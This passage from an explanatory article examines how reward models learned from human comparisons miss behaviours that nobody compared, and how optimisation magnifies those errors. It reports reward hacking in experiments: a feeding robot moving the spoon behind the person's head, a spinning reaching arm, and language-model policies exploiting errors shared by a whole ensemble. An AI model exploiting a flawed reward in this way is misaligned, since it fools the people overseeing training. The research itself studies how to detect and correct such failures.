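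The same method applies to language models, with a prompt as the situation and a response as the behaviour. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) describe a procedure in which existing models write several responses to each prompt and a person ranks them. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs.

### Which comparisons does the learner request?

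Uncertainty sampling also applies directly to comparisons. For every candidate pair, the learner predicts the probability that one item is preferred to the other. It then queries the pairs whose probability is closest to 50%, which are those with the smallest difference in predicted reward.

Christiano and colleagues instead train an ensemble of reward models, each on a different resample of the judgements. They have every model predict the winner of many candidate pairs, then query the pairs on which the predictions vary most. They call this a crude approximation and would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

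As with single labels, a prediction of 50% doesn't show whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. The two behaviours can even be identical, in which case the answer teaches nothing. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) found that volume removal, a popular rule for choosing comparisons, gives such queries the highest possible score. Volume removal starts with a weight on every candidate reward function, multiplies each weight by the probability that the function gives to the person's answer, and looks for the query that removes the most total weight. When the two options are identical, every function gives either answer a probability of 50%, so any answer removes half the weight but leaves the relative weights unchanged. According to *Asking Easy Questions*, the rule works in practice because its optimisation problem is hard enough that the search usually fails to find these queries.

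The paper's alternative is to maximise information gain, the same quantity BALD measures for a classifier. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, offers both rules along with disagreement, Thompson sampling and a rule based on regret. The regret rule finds the best behaviour under each reward function that is still plausible, then selects a pair of these behaviours to compare for which acting on the wrong function would lose a lot of reward.

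### Two reasons why nobody is asked

A behaviour is unqueried if it appears in none of the comparisons shown to people. This may be because no candidate pair contains it. For example, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) selects its queries from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so no query can include behaviour outside that collection. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the candidates come from the policy's behaviour, so a manoeuvre that the policy never performs can't appear in a candidate pair.

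Alternatively, the pool may contain pairs with the behaviour, but the reward model is so confident about which option will be preferred that the query rule doesn't select them. Only this case corresponds to a classifier's missed region.

The two cases need different remedies. Suppose 1% of the recorded behaviours involve an accident. A random pair then has about a 2% chance of including one, so 700 random comparisons would include about 14 such pairs, even if uncertainty sampling would have skipped them all. If none of the recordings contain accidents, no selection method will help, and someone has to add recordings that do.

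*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) widens it by generating behaviours that never took place. The method learns how the environment responds to actions, uses this to construct possible behaviours, and asks a person to assign rewards to them directly instead of comparing them. It constructs four types:

- behaviours about whose reward the model is most uncertain
- behaviours with the highest predicted reward, to catch a policy that would exploit errors in the reward model
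- behaviours with the lowest predicted reward, to explore unsafe states without entering them
- behaviours unlike those already seen, whatever their predicted reward

Only the first type follows uncertainty sampling. The other three can reach behaviours that the reward model is confidently wrong about. But they still depend on a learned simulator of the environment, which may not show anything breaking if nothing broke in its training data.

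### The robot and the vase

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a room. People value a fast run at 4 and a breakage at −10, so a fast run that breaks something is worth −6. All the early comparisons come from an empty room, where nothing can break. The reward model learns a weight of 4 for speed. It has a feature for breakage, but the runs being compared never differ in breakage, so the usual penalty on large weights sets the breakage weight to 0.

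The pool comes from a furnished room in which every fast run knocks over a vase and every slow run breaks nothing. When the model compares a fast run with a slow one, it computes a reward difference of 4 and predicts a 98% probability that people will prefer the fast run. The true difference is −6, and the true probability is 0.25%.

Uncertainty sampling ranks this pair last. The learner first queries pairs of two slow runs or two fast runs, because their predicted rewards are equal. With 50 fast and 50 slow runs, there are 2,450 such pairs, and the answers contain no information about breakage. An ensemble wouldn't help if its members all learned from the same empty room and, like the earlier ensembles, agreed on the wrong answer. The order also stays the same under Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption caps every prediction at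 95% and lowers the one for this pair to 93%, which is still the most certain in the pool.

The miss depends on speed and breakage always occurring together in the furnished room. If that room also had a fast run that missed the vase, the learner could compare it with a fast run that hit it. Because the two would differ only in breakage, the model would predict 50%, and the pair would tie for first in the uncertainty ranking. Comparing runs from different rooms would have the same effect, because the pool would include fast runs from the empty room. Christiano and colleagues compare clips that start from different situations, but the responses in a language-model comparison usually answer the same prompt.

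Representing uncertainty better can also reveal the problem. The model's estimate of 0 for breakage reflects a lack of evidence. A Bayesian learner can represent that lack with a prior, which is a range of plausible weights before any relevant comparison arrives. Suppose the prior for the breakage weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the speed weight is known to be 4. The average predicted probability that the fast run is preferred to the slow one is then about 65%. The table compares three pairs.

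| Pair | Prediction with breakage weight fixed at 0 | Average prediction under the prior | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slow runs, nothing broken | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Fast run with breakage, slow run without | 98% | 65% | 0.76 bits |
| Fast run with breakage, fast run without | 50% | 50% | 0.81 bits |

Under the prior, a rule that queries the pair closest to 50% would still start with the two slow runs, whereas information gain ranks that pair last. In the furnished room, where the pair in the bottom row isn't available, information gain chooses to compare the fast run with the slow one. A single answer in favour of the slow run would move the average estimate of the breakage weight from 0 to about −10.5.

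The width of the prior is an assumption, as the length scale was for a Gaussian process. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the average prediction would still be 97%.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a rule that selects pairs whose difference in features is poorly covered by earlier comparisons, regardless of the predicted winner. In the example, the earlier pairs differed only in speed, so any pair that differs in breakage ranks above all the others. The learner would immediately query the fast run against the slow one, even though the model's prediction for that pair is 98%.

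### When the model has no feature for breakage

All these repairs work only if the model represents breakage. If its only feature is speed, a fast run that breaks a vase has the same features as an equally fast run in an empty room. The model then has no breakage weight for a prior to cover, and a coverage rule can't distinguish the two runs.

Even the right comparisons would then have a limited effect. Suppose people judge equal numbers of fast-against-slow pairs in the empty and the furnished room. They nearly always prefer the fast run in the empty room and the slow run in the furnished one, so the fast run wins about 49% of the comparisons overall. The best speed weight is therefore close to zero, and the model predicts close to 50% for all these pairs. It is no longer falsely confident, but it still can't predict which run people prefer in either room. Because the predictions stay close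 to 50%, uncertainty sampling may keep querying these pairs without any benefit.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses systems that optimise a reward that leaves out something people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes, people want more of each, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. The reward increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could move resources from it to a rewarded attribute and increase the reward further.

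One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The value to people is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. No attribute can fall below 0. With invented starting values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, the total value is 18. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the state with the highest reward sets each of these to about 7.1 and the other two to 0. The reward rises from 6 to about 14.1, while the total value falls from 18 to about 14.1.

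Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an ignored attribute to its minimum need not be harmful, and their main theorem gives the conditions under which it always is. Roughly, if an extremely high or low value of one attribute makes any state unacceptable overall, then optimising any incomplete reward will cause an arbitrarily large loss, provided the ignored attributes can fall far enough.

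This argument works only because steering around the vase takes time. If the robot could go just as fast while avoiding it, a reward model that ignored breakage would score both routes equally, and whether the robot hit the vase would depend on which route the policy already tended to take.

### What optimisation does to an error

In the four-group example, missing group B added 5% to the classifier's error, and using the classifier doesn't change how common B is. A policy, by contrast, learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so a rare mistake can become its normal behaviour.

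Developers usually limit how far the policy moves from a reference policy, such as the language model before this stage of training. They do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's distribution of behaviours is from the reference policy's. To get the best policy under this combined objective, multiply the reference probability of each behaviour by e^(r/β), where r is the behaviour's reward, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

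Suppose the reference policy in the furnished room makes a slow run 99% of the time and a fast run with a breakage 1% of the time. The table shows what happens as β falls and the policy follows the learned reward more closely.

| Policy | Share of runs with a breakage | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| β = 2 | 7% | 0.28 | −0.42 |
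| β = 1 | 36% | 1.42 | −2.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 97% | 3.87 | −5.81 |

The learned reward rises at every step while the true reward falls, so anyone who watches only the learned reward will see steady improvement.

Rarity under the reference policy gives little protection. With a reference share of 1%, breakages make up half of all runs when β is about 0.87. With a reference share of one in a million, they make up half when β is about 0.29. A penalty about one third as strong therefore offsets a 10,000-fold drop in the reference share.

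By contrast, training makes an underrated behaviour rarer. Suppose the reference policy takes a back corridor in 1% of its runs, and the reward model gives this a reward of −4 although its true reward is 6. At β = 1, if the other runs have a learned reward of 0, the trained policy will use the corridor about once in 5,400 runs. It misses a good route, and people see almost no examples that could reveal the mistake.

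When the queries come from the policy's own behaviour, this difference also affects which errors people get to correct. As the policy is optimised, it produces more and more of the behaviour that the reward model overrates, which brings that behaviour into the pool. Christiano and colleagues collect judgements throughout training partly to stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Underrated behaviour disappears from the pool, so queries that first missed the error because the reward model was confident later miss it because there are no candidates that show the behaviour.

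Even overrated behaviour isn't corrected automatically. Once nearly every run is fast and breaks a vase, most candidate pairs contain two such runs, and comparing them gives no information about breakage. Short clips may help, since one clip can show the vase falling and another an equally fast stretch without an accident. The model predicts 50% for that pair, and the answer is informative.

### Does a low average error guarantee a good policy?

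Developers commonly test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. Zhu and colleagues prove that a good result on this test doesn't guarantee a good policy, using an example with only four possible actions. In their example, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Of the n comparisons, one is between actions 2 and 3, and the rest are between actions 1 and 2.

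Action 3 is better than action 2 by 1, so a person will choose action 2 by chance about 27% of the time. The table shows roughly what the model learns when this happens and n is large.

| Action | True reward | Learned reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | n − 1 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | n |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

The model has correctly learned that action 1 is better than action 2 by 0.1, so it predicts almost all the comparisons as well as possible. Its average error over the compared pairs shrinks towards zero as n grows. It also has the right reward for action 4, which is never compared, because the features that distinguish action 1 from action 2 also determine action 4's reward. But a policy that picks the highest learned reward picks action 1 and loses 1.0 compared with action 4. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least 0.1 however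 large n is.

The proof fixes the number of comparisons between actions 2 and 3 at one. A learner that kept drawing both pairs at random would soon correct the unlucky answer, but one that used uncertainty sampling might not. If these were the only two pairs in the pool, the model would predict about a 52% chance that action 1 is preferred to action 2, once it had enough comparisons of them, and about an 80% chance that action 2 is preferred to action 3. The learner would keep querying the first pair, because that prediction is closer to 50%, and would produce much the same lopsided data as in the proof.

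Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy that maximises a lower bound on the reward instead of the estimated reward. The bound falls further below the estimate where the comparisons provide less evidence. The bounds for actions 1 and 2 are low because these actions depend on a weight measured in only one comparison, while the value of action 4 depends on a well-estimated weight. The loss in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with pessimism. In the furnished room, subtracting one standard deviation of the breakage prior would give the fast run a reward of 4 − 10 = −6, and the robot would go slowly.

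Pessimism limits the damage from an error but doesn't help people discover it. It also makes the policy avoid unfamiliar behaviour that happens to be good, such as the back corridor. *RewardUQ* (2026), a review of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, lists approaches that steer a policy away from uncertain rewards and others that give it a bonus for exploring them. Steering away protects the policy from overrated behaviour, while exploring gives people a chance to find underrated behaviour.

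A low error does guarantee a good policy under extra conditions, which Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, work out for language models. They assume that the learned rewards are bounded, that training includes the KL penalty, and that no policy within a certain KL distance of the reference policy produces any response more than C times as often as the reference policy does. If ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

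C√ε.

The factor C measures how much optimisation can magnify a rare error. In the furnished room with one breakage in a million runs, the error of 10 on those runs gives ε = 0.0001, so √ε is 0.01. At β = 2, the trained policy breaks things about 7.4 times as often as the reference policy, and 7.4 × 0.01 is about 0.07, which is reassuringly small. At β = 0.29, it breaks things about 500,000 times as often, and the product is 5,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

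The theorem requires a larger C than this calculation does, because C has to cover every policy within the allowed KL distance, not only the trained one. Even at β = 2, that distance allows a policy that breaks something in a third of its runs, which puts C above 300,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can be very large, and they assume it is reasonably small. Developers can't confirm that assumption by measuring the reward model's average error.

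Song and colleagues also study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO can shift probability to a response that no candidate pair contains. Their example has three possible responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. DPO can fit the comparisons between the other two almost perfectly while slightly underestimating both their rewards. This lowers the total probability of those two, and the third response gets the remainder. With β = 1 and an underestimate of 0.1, the third response gets about 9.5% of the probability, although nobody has judged it.

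Song and colleagues conclude that DPO's performance can be infinitely bad in this situation. The infinity comes from the KL penalty, which has no upper limit for a response the reference policy never gives. The response's true reward is bounded, so the harm to people might be small. Ordinary language models also give every response at least a tiny probability, which makes the penalty huge instead of infinite. Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward and the KL penalty would never produce the third response. This protects people if the response is bad, but if it is the best of the three, the policy will never learn to give it, and the people judging the policy's behaviour will never find out that it is the best.

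## What have experiments on reward learning found?

Some experiments have found reward models that are badly wrong about behaviours nobody compared. Others have tested whether choosing comparisons by uncertainty works better than choosing them at random, with mixed results. Neither kind of experiment shows on its own that uncertainty sampling missed a region. To show this, an experiment would need a pool that contains comparisons from the region, a reward model that is confidently wrong about them, and a random sampler that corrects the error with the same number of queries. The main experiments on reward learning each lack at least one of these.

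### Does choosing by uncertainty beat random choice?

In simulated robotics and games, choosing queries by uncertainty usually helps, but the gain can be small. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and queried the ones on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. They then repeated the training with random pairs. In both versions, the task's true reward, rather than a person, determined the answers, with 700 answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say it helped on about three quarters of tasks.

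*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that, on a simulated running robot, selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement beat selecting them at random in every setting tested. The gain was largest when the learner started with 50 comparisons. The paper suggests that 25 were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without further selection.

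*LEMUR* (2026) studies policies that must satisfy several teachers with conflicting preferences. Querying the most uncertain pairs, again chosen from ten times as many candidates, gave only a modest gain over random choice. How much behaviour each query covered mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had also found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, though less per frame. A longer clip is more likely to show something rare, so it may also make a missed region less likely.

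### A null result with language models

Selecting comparisons well would save a lot of labeling time for language models. At five minutes per comparison, 100,000 comparisons take one person about four years of full-time work. Gleave and Irving therefore tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons needed. Their reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts. The data were 92,858 human comparisons, with each answer hidden until the learner selected it. For each query, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random, picked one, and received the human answer, repeating this until it had 4,096 answers.

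The experiments tested uncertainty sampling, the disagreement rule from Christiano and colleagues, and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and chooses the comparison with the highest reward under that member.

None of the sampling methods tested did significantly better than random choice over five runs with a 417-million-parameter model. There was little room for improvement, because even when trained on all the comparisons, a model of this size agreed with the human answers on only 61.8% of test pairs, about 12 percentage points better than guessing.

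Under this design, uncertainty sampling can also neglect confident predictions almost entirely. The learner picks a comparison from the half about which the model is most confident only if all 16 candidates come from that half, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536. If the model's ranking stayed fixed, 4,096 queries would include an average of 0.06 comparisons from the confident half, compared with about 2,048 under random choice.

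This neglect did not noticeably lower average accuracy, but the average could hide a missed region, as it can with classifiers. If the model got every comparison wrong in a region with 2% of the test pairs, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.2 percentage points. Gleave and Irving did not break down their results by topic or type of summary, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model missed a region.

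The researchers suspected that uncertainty sampling did no better than random choice because it favoured close calls, on which people themselves disagree. Choosing queries by how much the ensemble's members disagreed should avoid this problem. When that failed, they checked whether the disagreement predicted the ensemble's errors.

### Does disagreement show where a reward model is wrong?

Human answers are too noisy to reveal the true probability that people prefer one summary to another. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They drew artificial answers from these predictions, trained ensembles on some of the answers, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions were from the true probabilities. If disagreement is a good indicator of error, an ensemble's members should disagree most where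 its error is largest.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three models and 0.36 for one of 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement and error ranked the comparisons in the same order. At 0.36, assuming bell-shaped distributions, about a quarter of the comparisons with the worst tenth of errors would be in the half on which the ensemble agreed most. A learner that queried by disagreement would be slow to query them.

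Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. As in the four-group example, this didn't mean that the model's confidence could be used to tell which of its predictions were wrong.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring false confidence in a reward model for language. It doesn't identify a missed region, though, because the low correlation could come from errors scattered over many unrelated comparisons. The test also can't detect errors that the ensemble shares with the model that supplied the "true" probabilities.

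Gleave and Irving blame the way they built the ensemble. All its members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in a random final layer and in the comparisons used to fine-tune them. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each member close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members close to one another. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately.

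### Spreading queries over prompts

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for the null result. Retraining a large model after every answer takes too much computation, so learners choose comparisons in batches. BALD scores each comparison separately. If 100 nearly identical comparisons have the highest scores, it can put them all in the same batch, even though the first few answers would have settled the rest.

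Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety. It represents each prompt by its embedding and chooses the comparison with the highest value of

BALD + β [log D − ψ(n + 1)/d].

D measures the distance from the prompt to its near neighbours among all the prompts, so it is large for unusual prompts. n is the number of prompts already chosen from this neighbourhood, and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, so a prompt's score falls as the learner chooses similar ones. BAL-PM updates n after every choice, even within a batch, while the BALD scores stay fixed until retraining. The constant β sets the weight of variety in the score.

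To limit the computation the ensemble needed, Melo and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained several small networks on its output. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human answers than random choice to reach the same performance on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries.

This is the strongest result in favour of active selection for language models among these studies. It doesn't contradict Gleave and Irving's null result, since they tested rules without the variety term. The two studies also trained their reward models differently, which could explain part of the difference in their results. BAL-PM also beat methods that avoid duplicates by adding randomness to the uncertainty scores, which is better evidence that the variety term helps.

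The variety term could uncover some missed regions because it doesn't depend on the reward model's predictions. If the pool contains medical questions and nobody has judged any answers to them, those prompts score highly even when every model in the ensemble agrees about the answers. But the term depends only on the prompt, which corresponds to the room in the earlier example of the robot and the vase. BAL-PM would favor comparisons from the furnished room, but the variety term would be the same for every pair of runs there. Only the BALD term would affect whether two slow runs were compared before a slow run and a fast one that breaks a vase. If the ensemble wrongly agreed that the fast run was better, BAL-PM could still leave that comparison until last.

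The savings are also averages, measured by the probability that the reward model assigns to people's answers. They don't show whether BAL-PM found regions that other methods missed.

### Accurate predictions and failed policies

The clearest evidence of false confidence in reward models comes from an experiment that did not select queries by uncertainty. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on plenty of comparisons, then trained policies on the learned rewards. They took a policy that performed each task well and made it act randomly on between 0% and 100% of its steps, which produced 324 runs of varying quality. They then used the true reward to pick the better run in every possible pair, giving 52,326 comparisons.

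The tasks were to move a robot arm to a target, feed a person with a spoon, and scratch an itch on a person's arm. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
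| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the policies did not fail for lack of training. In each task, the reward model scored the worse policy higher, and with high confidence. Even the smallest gap, 6.3 points in the scratching task, corresponds to a 99.8% probability under the Bradley-Terry model that a person would prefer the failing policy. If these runs had been in a pool, uncertainty sampling would have ranked a comparison between them near the bottom.

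In nearly all the feeding robot's runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model used the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, which was negative when the spoon was behind it. Runs with smaller values were nearly always better in the comparisons, so the model learned to reward smaller values without limit. The policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun at high speed, because fast movement had been slightly more common in good runs.

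When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons of the same kind from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in the feeding task but only from zero to about 1% in the scratching task. Accuracy on new pairs predicted success poorly. In some tests, a model with 99.5% accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

A larger network could even make the problem worse. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards using a score that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. The larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's on the states in the original comparisons (0.21 versus 0.23), but farther from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.71 versus 0.60).

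The experiment also tested what happens when the reward model can't observe something that people care about. In one version of the feeding task, the model couldn't see what happened to the food. The policy trained with this model brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had the missing information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view, so the failure came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what to reward without seeing the food.

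Not every task produced a misleading reward. With a simulated running robot, the reward model rated the better policy higher when trained on the largest set of comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

These failures involve behaviour that was missing from the original data. No run in that data spun like the trained reaching robot, so random selection from the same pool would also have missed the error. The experiment shows that reward models can be confidently wrong outside their data, but it doesn't show that uncertainty sampling skipped a comparison that would have corrected them.

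### Do new comparisons during training correct the error?

If the error shows in the trained policy's behaviour, people could judge that behaviour and retrain the reward model. To test whether this helps, Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. An untrained player seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably contained few examples of winning.

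Spreading the comparisons throughout training worked much better, but it doesn't always fix the problem. In each round, Tien and colleagues recorded ten runs of their latest policy, compared them with the original runs and with one another, and trained both the reward model and the policy further. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted comparisons very accurately, but the policy still performed badly.

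A shortage of new comparisons is unlikely to explain this. If Tien and colleagues started from the 324 original runs, each round added 3,285 comparisons, so by the end the new ones outnumbered the old by about three to one. The policy may have switched to another overrated behaviour each time people corrected the last one, but Tien and colleagues did not trace the cause, and they describe the test as preliminary.

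They also tried to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the original comparisons. They trained a separate network to distinguish familiar behaviour from new behaviour, and subtracted a penalty for anything that looked new. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in that network too. The KL penalty used with language models doesn't depend on a learned detector, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

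### Training a second policy on the same reward

A policy can do well despite large errors in its reward model, as long as it never encounters them. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for such errors by freezing the reward model at the end of training and using it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy had to learn from the finished reward alone, whereas the original had learned alongside the reward model, with new comparisons arriving as it improved.

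They used a simulated running robot and 2,000 comparisons between randomly chosen clips. They varied how long the original policy practised between rounds of comparisons, so that its total practice ranged from one million to eight million steps. At each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new policies on each reward model.

Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse. With eight million steps, the original policy was good for most of the training, so most clips showed it running well, while the clips from one million steps covered a wider range of quality. McKinney and colleagues think that the reward model in the first case learned too little about mediocre behaviour to guide a new policy through that stage. In a small grid world, extra training of the original policy made little difference to how well the new policies performed.

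Comparisons gathered mostly from a skilled policy leave out clumsy behaviour. The problem in Pong was the opposite, because comparisons gathered only at the start of training left out skilled behaviour. Christiano and colleagues partly addressed both problems by asking for many comparisons early in training and then continuing at a falling rate.

McKinney and colleagues' result shows that a region with few comparisons can remain harmless until somebody uses the reward model for a new purpose. This matters if developers reuse a reward model to train a more capable policy. McKinney and colleagues chose their comparisons at random, so their result can't be an example of uncertainty sampling missing a region.

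Later work suggests that the weakness depends on the method and the amount of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a flawed reward function. The corrected rewards passed the same test in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic, where new policies came close to the best possible performance. But in the glucose task, a new policy performed worse when it trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps, which avoids the remaining errors without removing them.

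### Asking about behaviour that never happened

If the policy never produces a behaviour, the system can construct an example and ask about it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* tested this idea with a method called ReQueST, which constructs behaviours with high uncertainty, high predicted reward, low predicted reward or high novelty. The tests used simulated people who always gave the correct reward.

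In one experiment, an agent moved around a square map that contained a goal and a trap. During training it always started in the lower left corner, near the goal and far from the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right corner, with the trap in its way. Two ordinary methods collected feedback only on positions that the agent reached during training, either by following the learned reward or by moving at random. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could collect feedback on any position on the map. Its reward model identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

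The ordinary methods failed because the trap was missing from their pool, so better selection from that pool would not have helped. A fairer test of ReQueST's selection rules is to compare them with a random sampler that can use the same constructed behaviours. On the map, the reward model also learned about the trap from random positions, but more slowly. Much of the benefit there came from widening the pool, and selection mainly reduced the number of queries needed. The difference was larger in a car racing game, where ReQueST clearly beat random selection.

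The map also provides a small example of false confidence and its correction. The first examples showed the agent crossing neutral ground and reaching the goal by moving up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that going farther in that direction would be even better, so it gave its highest rewards to the far corner. ReQueST's search for high predicted rewards went to that corner, where the simulated person labelled the positions neutral. The same search could have exposed the feeding robot's error before a policy learned it, if the simulator could represent a spoon behind someone's head.

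The learner may not have needed the search for high rewards, however. When the researchers removed one type of query at a time, performance on the map suffered only without the uncertainty queries. The remaining types could evidently make up for the loss of any other, and the novelty queries also tended to land in the corners. In the racing game, the search for low predicted rewards was the most valuable type because it showed the car leaving the road, which rarely happened in ordinary driving. Each type of query makes up for the others' weaknesses in some tasks, and nobody can tell in advance which one a new task will need.

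ReQueST did no better than the ordinary methods, and sometimes did worse, when the agent was tested from the same starting position as in training, where the pool already contained what the learner needed. Constructed behaviours can also be hard to judge. On the map, the method had to ignore whether the agent could get from its starting point to the position in the query. In the racing game, it worked best when it constructed only realistic driving.

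In a third test, the learner had to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 after training in an environment that contained only 5 to 9. ReQueST did much better than methods that could query only the digits in that environment. But the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten digits, so it could already produce the missing ones. A generator trained without them might not have produced them.

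### What can an ensemble correct?

An ensemble can help even if the learner doesn't use it to select queries. McKinney and colleagues showed this in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned its reward by staying in one of them. The original policy rarely left that room, so few comparisons showed the other room. A single reward model sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any square in the correct room. Some new policies trained on such a model went to the wrong room and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five models, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

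Averaging works if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error about an unfamiliar square has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of five has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, so an extremely high reward becomes much less likely. If every two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is

√(0.8 + 0.2/5) = 0.92.

Adding more models could never bring it below 0.89. Averaging therefore does little about an error that the members share.

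Experiments on language models have found both kinds of error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that a policy optimised for one reward model often scored no better on another trained on the same comparisons. The two models had learned different rewards, so an ensemble could detect these errors. Ensembles reduced the problem both in training a policy and in choosing the best of several finished responses.

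Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when the members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pretraining limited their own ensemble. Even with separate pretraining, however, Eisenstein and colleagues found several ways for a policy to earn undeserved reward from every member of the ensemble, because the members made similar errors. Selecting comparisons by disagreement would tend to miss the responses that exploit these errors.

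Later work has mostly tried to get varied models without pretraining several language models, which takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews some of these attempts. One gives a single shared network several final layers that each predict a reward. Another adds a different set of small trainable adjustments, known as LoRA, to each copy of the model. In a comparison that the paper cites, the LoRA ensembles were better at preventing policies from exploiting the reward model. The members of these ensembles still share most of what they learned in pretraining, which Gleave and Irving thought was the source of the problem.
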